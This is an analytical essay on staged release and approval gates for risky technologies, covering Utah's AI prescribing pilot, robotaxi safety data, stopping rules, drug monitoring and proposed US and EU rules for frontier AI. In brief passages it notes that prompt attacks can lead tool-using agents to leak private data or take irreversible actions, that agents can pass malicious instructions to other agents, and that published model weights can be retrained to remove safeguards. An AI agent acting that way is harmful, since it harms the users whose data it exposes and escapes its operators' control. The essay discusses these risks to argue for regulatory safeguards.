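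The office kept the pilot going and gave its reasons in a *Policy Memorandum* (2026). It accepted that the AI relies on pharmacy records, which may lack laboratory results, blood pressure readings, allergies and notes that a hospital has stopped a drug. But it pointed out that pharmacists and online doctors often renew prescriptions with no more information. This comparison is fair for a single emergency refill but less convincing for years of treatment, and the office conceded that the missing information matters most in long-term disease.

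The office made a better change to the rule for when physicians can stop approving each renewal in advance. Originally, they could stop after 250 prescriptions in total, barely more than one per drug. Now each group of medications has to reach 250 separately, and the office must still approve the change. With a clean record, the limit for each group is then 1.2%. The office also removed two drugs, including flecainide, which treats irregular heartbeats.

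### Robotaxis and the miles they need

The best-known calculation of this kind is in *Driving to Safety* (2016), a study of self-driving cars by Kalra and Paddock of the RAND Corporation. It starts from the American road death rate, then about 1.09 per 100 million miles. By the rule of three, a self-driving fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that its rate was no higher. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need more than 12 years to cover that distance. The fleet would need about 11 billion miles to show that it was 20% safer than human drivers.

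*Certified Control* (2021) compared the 275 million miles with the 20 million that Waymo, the largest American robotaxi company, claimed at the time. By September 2025, Waymo's published safety data covered 127 million miles with no human driver. That is still too few to settle the question about deaths. Over that distance, a fleet exactly as deadly as human drivers would cause about 1.4 deaths on average and would have a 25% chance of causing none.

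The answer also depends on which deaths count. In January 2025, a speeding car in San Francisco hit a line of stopped vehicles, including an empty Waymo, and a person died. The Waymo was not at fault, but the death rate for human drivers also includes deaths in crashes where the driver was not at fault, so a fair comparison has to either count such deaths for both or exclude them for both.

Injuries are much more common than deaths, so the evidence on them is better. Waymo researchers Kusano and colleagues (2025) compared 56.7 million driverless miles with human driving in the same cities. They found 85% fewer crashes with suspected serious injuries and 92% fewer injury crashes involving pedestrians. The first figure had a wide margin of error because there were very few such crashes. Waymo's figures for 127 million miles were similar, with about 90% fewer serious-injury crashes and 80% fewer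 injury crashes of any kind. Differences in reporting could explain some of these large gaps but hardly all, so the cars were very probably safer than human drivers on the streets they used. A lower injury rate suggests a lower death rate too, although rare failures at high speed could make the two differ.

Miles driven in one city count only partly as evidence about another. A hundred million miles in Phoenix, San Francisco and Los Angeles are good evidence about ordinary junctions anywhere in America, but almost no evidence about driving on snow. For a hazard that exists only in the new city, n starts again at zero.

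New software raises a similar problem, since an update can introduce a fault or fail to remove one. In late 2025, Austin's school district recorded Waymo cars illegally passing stopped school buses at least 19 times. Some of these incidents happened after Waymo had changed the software to prevent them, and the company recalled the software that December. Waymo would have been wrong to count miles driven before the change as evidence that its cars now stopped for buses.

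The mileage record also did not show a problem that appears only at scale. When a power cut darkened traffic lights across San Francisco in December 2025, many Waymo cars sent requests for remote staff to confirm that it was safe to proceed. The requests piled up, cars blocked junctions, and the company suspended its service. If only a few cars had sent requests, staff would have answered in seconds.

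### Building confidence from past safe operation

Safety engineers have known since the 1990s that nobody can test enough to prove very low failure rates before release. Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020) explain in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* that the amount of failure-free driving needed may be infeasible. Lorenzo Strigini, one of their co-authors, has worked with colleagues on what to do instead.

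Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini describe an approach they call *confidence bootstrapping*. A company runs a few cars, uses their safe record to justify running more, and repeats the process. *Stochastic Modeling of Road Hazards on Intersections* (2025) notes that they consider the practice inevitable, because any claim of safety made before release has some chance of being wrong. They estimate how likely the next stage is to pass without an accident, which takes far less evidence than determining whether the cars will always be safe.

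Their method starts with θ, the probability, judged before any driving, that the car has no fault that could cause an accident. If it does have one, let q be the chance of an accident per trip. After n trips without an accident, the chance that the next m trips will also be free of accidents is

[θ + (1 − θ)(1 − q)^(n+m)] / [θ + (1 − θ)(1 − q)^n]

Nobody knows q, so the method uses the value that gives the lowest chance of an accident-free next stage. A large q would probably have caused an accident already, and a tiny one would rarely cause an accident in the next stage, so the worst value lies between them. The results below are therefore minimum values for that chance.

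| Size of the next stage | θ = 50% | θ = 90% |
|---|---|---|
| A tenth of all trips so far | 97% | 99.6% |
| Equal to all trips so far | 83% | 97% |
| Ten times all trips so far | 60% | 93% |

With θ at 50%, a company could expand by a tenth and be at least 97% sure of avoiding an accident in that stage. With θ at 90%, it could double the total number of trips and be about as sure. Stronger evidence from before release therefore lets a company grow faster.

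Any particular value of θ is hard to justify. *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (2019) suggests pairing the car's learned software with a simpler backup system that engineers can verify by ordinary methods, but says the wider problem of justifying such strong beliefs is unsolved. The guarantee also fails after a single accident caused by the car, because the accident proves that the car had a fault and so reduces θ to zero.

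Later work extends the method to software updates. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) describes studies that carry over evidence from before a change, on the assumption that the change was an improvement. Suppose assessors are 95% sure of this, and the old record gave an 83% chance of an accident-free next stage. If the two judgements are independent, the chance after the update is at least 79% (0.95 × 0.83), counting only the cases in which the update helped. After ten such updates with no new driving in between, this lower bound would fall to about 50%, so a company that updates its software every few weeks has to keep collecting new miles.

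### Rules for stopping

A stopping rule states in advance which events count, how many of them halt the release, who decides, and what happens to people already using the technology. Without one, a company that has spent a great deal on the release will be tempted to treat each harm as a special case.

Halting at the first harm is simple, but in a large stage it will often stop a product that is safe enough. This could happen, for example, if a regulator will tolerate one serious harm in 10,000 uses and the next stage has 10,000 uses.

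| Halt after | Chance of halting a product at the tolerable rate | Chance of halting one five times as dangerous |
|---|---|---|
| 1 harm | 63% | 99% |
| 2 harms | 26% | 96% |
| 3 harms | 8% | 88% |
| 4 harms | 2% | 73% |

Stopping after two or three injuries seems sensible if the injuries are broken wrists. After even one unexplained death, it makes more sense to pause, investigate, and restart if the death turns out to be unrelated to the technology. A pause is much less disruptive than a withdrawal, so fewer harms can be enough to trigger one.

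In Utah's pilot with Nolla, the company must report a severe adverse event to the state within 24 hours, and the AI may then prescribe only with a physician's prior approval. If the company misses a benchmark, the pilot stays at its current stage. The *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) and Nolla lasts 12 months and covers only the services in the company's proposal. It also forbids the company to disclaim liability for physical harm in its terms of service, which gives Nolla its own reason to stop early.

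In controlled trials of drugs, an independent committee usually reviews the results during the trial and can stop it for harm or for clear benefit. The committee has to allow for the number of times it looks. If it checked five times and stopped whenever the usual 5% test showed a difference, a useless drug would have about a 14% chance of showing one by luck. Committees therefore demand much stronger evidence of benefit at early checks, but they can reasonably accept weaker evidence of harm.

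A stopping rule also depends on honest reports. In August 2023, California allowed the robotaxi company Cruise to charge for rides across San Francisco at any hour. Within days one of its cars collided with a fire engine, and the state had Cruise halve its fleet. In October, a human driver struck a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise car, which hit her, stopped, and then dragged her about 20 feet while trying to pull over. Regulators could take the cars off the road in a day, but they needed the full video of the crash to know that they should. The state suspended Cruise's driverless permits three weeks later, partly because, it said, Cruise had withheld footage of the dragging. Cruise never carried paying passengers without a driver again.

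### Drug problems found after approval

Drugs have the longest record of monitoring results. Downing and colleagues (2017) followed all 222 novel drugs that the FDA approved between 2001 and 2010, for a median of nearly 12 years. New safety problems emerged for 71 of them, or 32%. They counted 123 events: 3 withdrawals, 61 new or stronger boxed warnings (the FDA's most serious kind) and 59 other safety announcements. Half of the affected drugs had been on sale for more than four years before the first event.

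These figures suggest that a regulator should expect to learn something important about roughly one new drug in three after the public has started taking it. This does not mean that a third of approvals were mistakes. The FDA withdrew very few of the drugs, and a warning can make a useful drug safer by keeping it from the patients most at risk. Problems were more common among drugs the FDA had approved through its accelerated route, which relies on early signs of benefit, so faster approval calls for closer monitoring.

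Monitoring often depends on voluntary reports, which seldom reveal a rise in an illness as common as heart attacks. To detect such a rise, regulators need health records for both people who take the drug and people who don't, and someone whose job is to compare the two groups.

### What a sandbox taught its regulator

In a *regulatory sandbox*, companies test products under a regulator's supervision, sometimes with certain rules relaxed. Utah's pilots treat real patients. Britain's medicines regulator, the MHRA, ran a more contained sandbox, the AI Airlock, from May 2024 to March 2025. Testers who took products into hospitals did not let the AI's output decide anyone's care. According to the MHRA's *AI Airlock Sandbox Pilot Programme Report* (2025), the pilot received 40 applications, and five companies started and four finished.

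AutoMedica makes software that looks up official clinical guidelines to answer medical questions. The software made nothing up in response to 436 questions, while a baseline model made something up 23 times. The difference is far too large to be luck, so looking things up clearly helped. But by the rule of three, the software's true error rate could still be as high as 0.7%, or nearly 700 false answers to 100,000 questions. The MHRA acknowledges that such errors may be rare in tests before sale and recommends watching for them afterwards.

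Another company, Newton's Tree, tested a system that monitors medical AI while hospitals use it. Across 180 reports from two hospitals, the system revealed that clinicians at one hospital were relying too heavily on the AI, partly because they were tired and short of time. A pilot at only the other hospital would have missed this. A third project, by Philips, used one language model to evaluate radiology reports written by another, and the MHRA warned that the evaluating model might repeat the other's errors instead of catching them.

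The MHRA learned more about its own rules than about the products. British rules gave no guidance on judging artificial medical text, and little on how to watch an AI whose performance changes after sale. Clinicians and manufacturers underused the existing schemes for reporting problems. The MHRA also concluded that gradual changes in a model, or clinicians' over-reliance on it, often go unnoticed until someone is harmed. An ordinary approval checks whether one product meets the existing rules, so it might not have uncovered any of these problems.

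The results could not support general release, and the MHRA never intended them to. MedRegs' *How the AI Airlock is charting a path for regulating AI* (2025), a post on the agency's blog, says the Airlock is not a route to market and calls its tests a snapshot of longer work by the companies. Seven organisations joined a second phase in autumn 2025.

### When staging protects people

Staged release protects people only if harm appears before the next stage begins. Suppose a technology causes an illness that takes two years to develop, and its users increase tenfold every six months, starting from 100. When the first patient falls ill, a million people will have used it. In the formula 3m/n, n should therefore include only people whom researchers have followed long enough to see the harm. Here n would be zero for the first two years, and the clean record would not justify any growth. The same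 applies to a plant that spreads only in a rare good season.

Someone must also be able to undo the release, or at least stop it from growing. A robotaxi company can park its fleet, and a regulator can take a cream off the market, although neither can reverse injuries that have already happened. Nobody could recall the bentgrass that escaped in Oregon. For the same reason, Utah's office is less willing to pilot a product when its wrong answers would be more harmful or harder to undo.

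An AI developer can switch off a model that runs on its own computers, but it may not be able to undo what the model has already done. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (Qi, Li et al., 2026) points out that an attack which makes a chatbot write something misleading can make an agent with tools leak private data or take other irreversible actions. For agents, the stages should therefore limit what the system may do as well as how many people use it. A company might let an agent only draft payments for the first month, then let it send payments up to a set amount.

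Once a developer publishes a model's weights, it can no longer set the size of a stage. Anyone can copy the files, run them without safety filters and train the model further. The developer cannot count these uses or halt them, so m in the formula has no upper bound. An improved version would not replace the copies that people already have.

A developer could offer the model through its own service first and publish the weights a year later. This would reveal many ordinary faults while the developer could still correct them. But a clean record from that year would apply to the model with its safeguards in place, and people who download the weights can remove them. Before the weights are published, evaluators would need to remove the safeguards, retrain the model as a determined attacker would, and test what it can then do.

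## Proposed approval gates for AI

A drug company needs the FDA's permission to sell a new drug, and several researchers and politicians want a regulator with similar power over frontier AI models. *An FDA for AI?* (Carpenter and Ezell, 2024) calls this *approval regulation*. The regulator requires a company to test its product before taking a step such as selling it, and uses the results to decide whether to allow that step.

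Testing and the power to refuse work best together, because a regulator needs evidence to judge a product and must be able to act on a bad result. According to Carpenter and Ezell, the combination also changes how companies behave. The regulator usually wants stronger evidence than the company does, so the company tests more than it would choose to. Drug companies also earn most from their newest products, so even a profitable company has reason to stay on good terms with the agency that will judge its next drug. The same should be true of AI companies, which replace their best models every few months.

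The closest proposal to the FDA's system came from the Ada Lovelace Institute in 2023 and remains a discussion paper. It would require approval before the sale of any highly capable general-purpose model and, in high-risk fields, again before anyone builds a product on it. Outside auditors would check each model, and fees from developers would help pay for the regulator. If a model proved harmful, its developer would have to restrict, suspend or retire it. The institute admits that the FDA mostly judges a medical device for a narrow purpose, which a general-purpose model doesn't have.

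### Gates that companies set for themselves

AI companies already test their models against written rules, but they make the final decision themselves. Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, published in 2023, required stronger safeguards as models gained more dangerous abilities, and the company promised to pause if the safeguards were not ready. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework is similar. For example, it requires extra safeguards before the release of a model that could help a novice make a known biological weapon.

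These gates can work well. In May 2025, Anthropic had not established that Claude Opus 4 could give that kind of help with weapons, but could not rule it out, so it released the model with the stronger safeguards. Under this rule, as in an equivalence test, uncertainty counted against the product.

Companies can weaken these gates by changing their own rules. The 2025 version of OpenAI's framework lets the company relax its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its promise to pause regardless of what its competitors did, arguing that stopping alone would achieve little. Both companies have a point about competition, but their gates now give less protection during a race, when it is most needed.

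In September 2026, a coalition of advocacy groups wrote to the Senate asking for binding government standards and mandatory independent audits, arguing that AI companies' recent promises of openness were still only voluntary (ARI, 2026). But outside checks are becoming harder to avoid. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that the White House's SI Force has given frontier developers until 31 December to hire external safety auditors.

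### The informal American gate

No federal law requires an American company to get permission before releasing a model, but since June 2026 the government has had a large say in the decision. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (Center for American Progress, 2026) reports that the president signed an AI order on 2 June stating that it did not authorise mandatory licensing, and that ten days later the Commerce Department applied export controls to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models and the public lost access to them.

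OpenAI launched GPT-5.6 on 26 June to only a small group of trusted partners, at the government's request. On 8 July, Axios reported that the administration had approved a broad launch. The administration finished a "voluntary framework" for such decisions in early August but did not publish it.

GPT-5.6 therefore had a staged release, but it lasted only 12 days. That was long enough for the partners to find faults that appear quickly in ordinary work. Trusted partners are also the people least likely to misuse a model, so a clean record from them would be weak evidence about what criminals might do with it. Because the government published no criteria, outsiders could not tell what result would have stopped the launch.

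The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, accepts that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate, but objects that a president with secret rules could hold back one company's model and approve a competitor's. Members of both parties have asked similar questions. A letter published by the Office of Rep. Liccardo asked the Commerce Department for its legal authority, its technical evaluations and its criteria for restoring access to Anthropic's models. In the Office of Sen. Gillibrand's *Senate AI Model Access Letter* (2026), senators asked what process and standards the administration uses to decide that a model is a security risk.

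### Three bills in Congress

As of early December 2026, Congress has three main proposals for a legal gate, and none has become law. According to Hashim and colleagues, all three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up tests for advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws.

The MONITOR Act most resembles drug approval, because a developer would need permission before releasing an advanced model. Independent organisations would do the testing. Senator Adam Schiff announced the bill on 3 December in a press release carried by Targeted News Service. Hashim and colleagues think it would in effect turn the administration's informal practice into law.

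The SAFE AI Act would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before the companies used them internally or released them. The government would set safety standards, and the Commerce Secretary could block a model that seemed unacceptably dangerous. Developers would be liable if their models took unintended actions that harmed third parties.

The draft also covers development. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's AI testing centre, could require companies to keep the growth of their models' abilities within stated limits and to maintain meaningful human oversight. Hashim and colleagues think these requirements would let CAISI ban fully automated AI research. The draft is the only one of the three proposals that would limit how much more capable a model may be than the last one. That limit matters because an earlier model's record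 is poor evidence about a much more capable model.

The three sponsors, one of them a Republican, published an outline on 19 November (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026)). A discussion draft followed, but they have not formally introduced a bill. The emergency power to halt a model would take effect almost immediately, and most other measures would take effect after 18 months. A company that released a new model every three months would release six in that time.

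The FRONTIER Act is less strict. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, led the original bill. It went to committee on 23 July, and LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) lists it as still pending there. Trahan has since published a revised version with no binding federal safety standards, and Obernolte has not formally joined it.

The *Section-by-Section Summary FRONTIER Act* (Office of Rep. Trahan, 2026) describes the July version of the bill, which covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. The largest developers would have to hire a licensed verifier to judge whether they had reduced catastrophic risk enough for each model's expected benefits to outweigh it. If the verifier found an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have 72 hours to tell the Commerce Secretary.

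The Secretary could then suspend or restrict the model. A provisional order would last 45 days, and a final one 90 days unless the Secretary made a new finding. The developer could demand a hearing, where the Secretary would have to justify the order. After that, the developer could go to court. These protections address much of the worry about secret or partisan decisions. But they reverse the FDA's burden of proof, since the developer can release the model unless the government makes a case against it.

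The July bill defines a catastrophic risk as one that could cause at least 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The definition would not cover a model whose bad medical advice killed 1,000 people one at a time. Ordinary product law might deal with such a model, but the verifier would have no duty to look for the problem.

Any of these gates would need enough skilled staff. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) reviews a framework in which CAISI must test each model before release but cannot block it, and the developer may release the model if CAISI misses a deadline. The institute concludes that CAISI's capacity limits how strong such a gate can be. It adds that, with about five frontier companies, government testing could be faster and more independent than creating a new industry of private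 assessors. That favours the approach in the SAFE AI Act. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office* makes a related criticism of the office that would license verifiers and review every incident report.

An earlier bill from Senators Hawley and Blumenthal would have the Energy Department test models before release (Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*). A July bill would let Homeland Security order a model shut down in some emergencies (Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill*, 2026). A September draft would let the federal government block models and would create a legal duty of care, but it would also override state AI laws (Stan's *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, 2026).

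Anthropic has also circulated a draft bill to lawmakers, which Politico published in October. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, judged the bill much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and argued that it might make dangerous releases legally harder to prevent than they are now.

The current Congress ends in early January 2027. Any bill it has not passed by then will lapse, and its sponsors will have to introduce it again.

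### The European Union's powers

The European Union's AI Act, passed in 2024 and already in force, does not require approval before release. It puts the strictest duties on general-purpose models with *systemic risk*, meaning those capable enough to cause large-scale harm. The Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the threshold in the July FRONTIER bill, is in this group. Developers must test these models, including adversarially, reduce the risks they find and report serious incidents.

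Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce these duties. It can demand documents, evaluate a model itself or appoint experts to do so, and require the developer to reduce a risk. It can also restrict sales of a model, withdraw the model from the market or recall it. Fines can reach 3% of a company's worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

These powers are strong, but the Commission will often use them only after a model has been released. They work well for faults that the developer can fix on its own computers, but would do little about a model whose weights are already public.

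### Why AI fits the FDA's system poorly

Carpenter and Ezell think approval regulation would be harder for AI than for drugs, for several reasons. A drug is an identifiable molecule, so regulators can pool the experiences of thousands of patients who took it. An AI product is harder to define, because companies and users keep modifying it. If a modified version causes harm, a regulator may not know whether the incident is evidence against the original.

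It is also unclear who should apply for approval. The original developer understands the model but may not know that a bank will use it to approve loans. The bank knows this but probably lacks the expertise and the access to the model needed to test it thoroughly.

A drug that fails its trial can sit on a shelf and is unlikely to hurt anyone, but a failed AI model is still on the company's computers, where staff can use it and thieves can try to steal it. Carpenter and Ezell therefore ask whether developers should need approval earlier, such as before a large training run. The SAFE AI Act's test before internal use would reduce this risk, but a thief could still steal an unapproved model.

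AI's harms are also more uncertain. Drug regulators know that many drugs can damage the liver, and they have standard ways to measure the damage and estimate its likelihood. Researchers can describe some AI harms but can't estimate their probability, and nobody has thought of others. Carpenter and Ezell compare red teaming to the stress tests that banks faced before the 2008 financial crisis, which did not include a severe enough fall in house prices. The rule of three has the same limit, since a clean test only bounds the rate of harms evaluators would have recognised.

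But Carpenter and Ezell also warn that an imaginable disaster doesn't justify the strictest possible rule, since someone can always imagine one. A regulator has to consider how people would respond to the danger, as well as how bad it could be.

Another problem is that AI risks can spread. A drug's side effects usually stop with the patient who took it, but one stolen copy of a model can produce millions more, and an AI agent that follows malicious instructions can pass them to other agents. A strict gate in one country would therefore give its people little protection from a model released in another. Carpenter and Ezell think common international rules matter far more for AI than for drugs.

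Enforcement is difficult even for an experienced regulator. Carpenter and Ezell cite a study which found that, by 2013, the makers of drugs the FDA approved in 2008 had fulfilled only 26 of their 85 commitments to do follow-up studies. American government agencies employed more than 60,000 bank examiners in 2022, and nobody watches AI companies on that scale. Carpenter and Ezell consider enforcement and the lack of established warning signs for catastrophic risk the greatest obstacles.

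### What could still work

Carpenter and Ezell do not rule out an approval gate for AI. The FDA's system took decades to build. A 1906 law mainly let the government inspect drugs already on sale and remove bad ones, much like the Commission's present powers over AI. In the 1930s Congress added a check before sale, and in 1962 it required proof of effectiveness. Meanwhile, researchers were working out how to run and analyse clinical trials, without which the later rules would have made little sense.

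Lighter AI rules could prepare regulators for an approval gate in the same way. If developers have to register models, publish test results and report incidents, regulators will gradually learn which changes make a model meaningfully different and which tests predict harm. Carpenter and Ezell expect this to take considerable time and money. They note that countries need not compete to have the weakest rules. European drug regulation was once looser than American regulation and later moved towards it.

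Training a frontier model is expensive and uses large data centres, so regulators may be able to detect it through the companies that supply the computing power. The Institute for Security and Technology counts about five frontier companies, which suggests there are still few enough to supervise. Cheaper training and better ways of modifying existing models could change that.

Gradual learning is risky because some mistakes do too much harm. After a poisonous medicine killed more than 100 Americans in 1937, Congress required safety checks before medicines could be sold. A country can learn from a disaster of that size, but Carpenter and Ezell acknowledge that the most severe AI risks could create a situation that is hard to escape. It therefore makes sense to develop ordinary AI rules step by step, but to require approval sooner for the few abilities that could cause such severe harm.

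### When a gate is worth the delay

One objection to any approval gate is that it delays the benefits of good systems. Carpenter and Ezell note that most of the cost of approval regulation comes from the experiments, rather than from the agency's decision. Companies would run some of those tests anyway, so the gate is responsible only for the extra ones.

Whether the delay is worthwhile depends on how good the test is. Suppose a new AI system would bring a benefit of $5 billion but has a 2% chance of also causing a loss of $100 billion. Testing it first would cost $1 billion in delay, whatever the result.

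- Releasing it now is worth 5 − 0.02 × 100 = 3.
- A perfect trial would stop the system in the 2% of cases where it is harmful, so testing first is worth 0.98 × 5 − 1 = 3.9.
- A trial that catches 30% of harmful systems would stop 0.6% of all systems and let through harmful ones 1.4% of the time. Testing first is then worth 0.994 × 5 − 0.014 × 100 − 1 = 2.57.

The perfect trial is better than releasing now, but the weak one is worse. If a trial never stops a safe system, the gate pays when

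share of harmful systems caught × chance of harm × (loss − benefit) > cost of delay

Here the trial has to detect more than 1 / (0.02 × 95), or about 53%, of harmful systems. The table shows how this threshold changes with the other numbers when the benefit stays at 5.

| Chance that the system is harmful | Loss if it is | Cost of delay | Share the trial must catch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 100 | 1 | 53% |
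| 5% | 100 | 1 | 21% |
| 1% | 100 | 1 | Even a perfect trial would not pay |
| 2% | 100 | 0.25 | 13% |
| 2% | 1,000 | 1 | 5% |

Two people can therefore agree about how good a test is and still disagree about the gate. Someone who puts the chance of harm at 1% should oppose the gate, while someone who puts the chance at 5% should accept it even with a mediocre test. Faster testing could reduce their disagreement, because if the loss from delay is only 0.25, a perfect trial is worthwhile even at a 1% chance of harm.

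False alarms make a gate less attractive. If the trial also stopped 5% of safe systems, it would have to catch about 66% of harmful ones to be worthwhile, instead of 53%. Legislators should know both rates before they make a test compulsory. Kaur found that developers rarely publish their red teams' detection rates, so a law could start by requiring them to.

### When the harm cannot be undone

The example assumes that a harmful system does all its damage before anyone can stop it. If the developer could withdraw it after a tenth of the damage, the loss would be 10 instead of 100. Releasing now would then be worth 4.8, while waiting for even a perfect trial would be worth 3.9. In that case, careful monitoring after release is the better choice, and the objection to a gate is right.

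If nobody can withdraw the system and the damage grows to 1,000, releasing now is worth −15. Testing first with the trial that catches 30% is better, at about −10, but still much worse than not releasing the system. Testing the system and releasing it if it passes makes sense only if the trial catches at least about 80% of harmful systems. For irreversible harms, a regulator therefore shouldn't approve a system merely because it has passed the best test available. Until the system is released, the regulator can also wait for a better test.

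Staged release also changes the result if the harm is limited to users. Suppose the loss is again 100 and a developer first releases the system to a tenth of its users. Making the rest wait reduces the plan's value by 0.9, and the first stage reveals 80% of harmful systems. A harmful system would cause a loss of only 10 in that stage, so the plan is worth about 3.5, which is better than releasing to everyone at once.

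But if the harm can spread from a few users to everyone, the first stage could cause the full loss of 100. The plan is then worth about 2, which is less than releasing to everyone immediately, because it delays the benefits without preventing the damage. Evaluators have to find this kind of harm before anyone outside the test can use the system.

### Whether approval favours large firms

Another objection is that large companies can afford approval more easily than small ones. A $20 million approval process would take 0.2% of a $10 billion budget but 20% of a $100 million one. The Ada Lovelace Institute accepts that high costs could reduce the number of developers and benefit established ones. It suggests less restrictive requirements for smaller companies with fewer users, and help in meeting them.

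The July version of the FRONTIER Act goes further, requiring only companies with revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion of AI development spending over three years to hire a verifier. This answers the objection, but it would not cover a small company that trains a very capable model or modifies someone else's. Having few users limits how many people can get bad advice from a model, but not the harm one user could do with its help in making a weapon.

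A better compromise would reduce fees and paperwork for small companies but give every model above a certain level of ability the same tests for severe harms. The government could run those tests itself so that small companies would not have to pay a private verifier.

### How the gates compare

| Gate | What the test must show | What it covers | Next stage | Who tests or monitors | Power to stop or withdraw |
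|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ada Lovelace Institute (proposal) | The model is safe and effective | Highly capable general-purpose models, and high-risk uses | General release after approval, with testing in a sandbox first if useful | Developers, outside auditors and the regulator | Developers must restrict, suspend or retire harmful models |
| MONITOR Act (bill) | The model merits government approval | Advanced models | Release after approval | Independent organisations | Government can refuse approval |
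| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | The model meets government standards | Frontier models, including those used internally | Release, with possible limits on growth in abilities | Government evaluators inside companies | Commerce Secretary can block release and issue emergency orders |
| FRONTIER Act (July bill) | Benefits outweigh catastrophic risk | Models above 10²⁶ operations, with verifiers for the largest developers | General release without prior approval | Licensed verifiers, with incident reports to the government | Orders lasting 45 or 90 days |
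| EU AI Act (in force) | The developer has assessed and reduced systemic risk | General-purpose models, with stricter duties for systemic risk | General release without prior approval | Developers, with evaluations by the Commission | Commission can restrict, withdraw or recall |
| Informal American gate (in use) | Not public | Frontier models chosen by the administration | For GPT-5.6, trusted partners and then the public | The administration, under unpublished rules | Export controls |
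| Company rules (in use) | The model lacks a dangerous ability, or its safeguards are strong enough | The company's own models | The company decides | The company and evaluators it chooses | The company decides |

Most of these gates would move a model straight from testing to general release. A regulator that is unsure about a model would often do better to approve it for a limited number of users or without certain tools, and to state what evidence would justify the next step. Utah did this with its acne pilot.

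The emergency orders in the July FRONTIER bill could work this way, because they let the Commerce Secretary restrict a model instead of suspending it. But the Secretary would first have to find an imminent catastrophic risk, and ordinary uncertainty about a new model would not meet that standard. A final order would also expire after 90 days unless the Secretary made a new finding, and 90 days is too short to learn about a harm that takes a year to appear.
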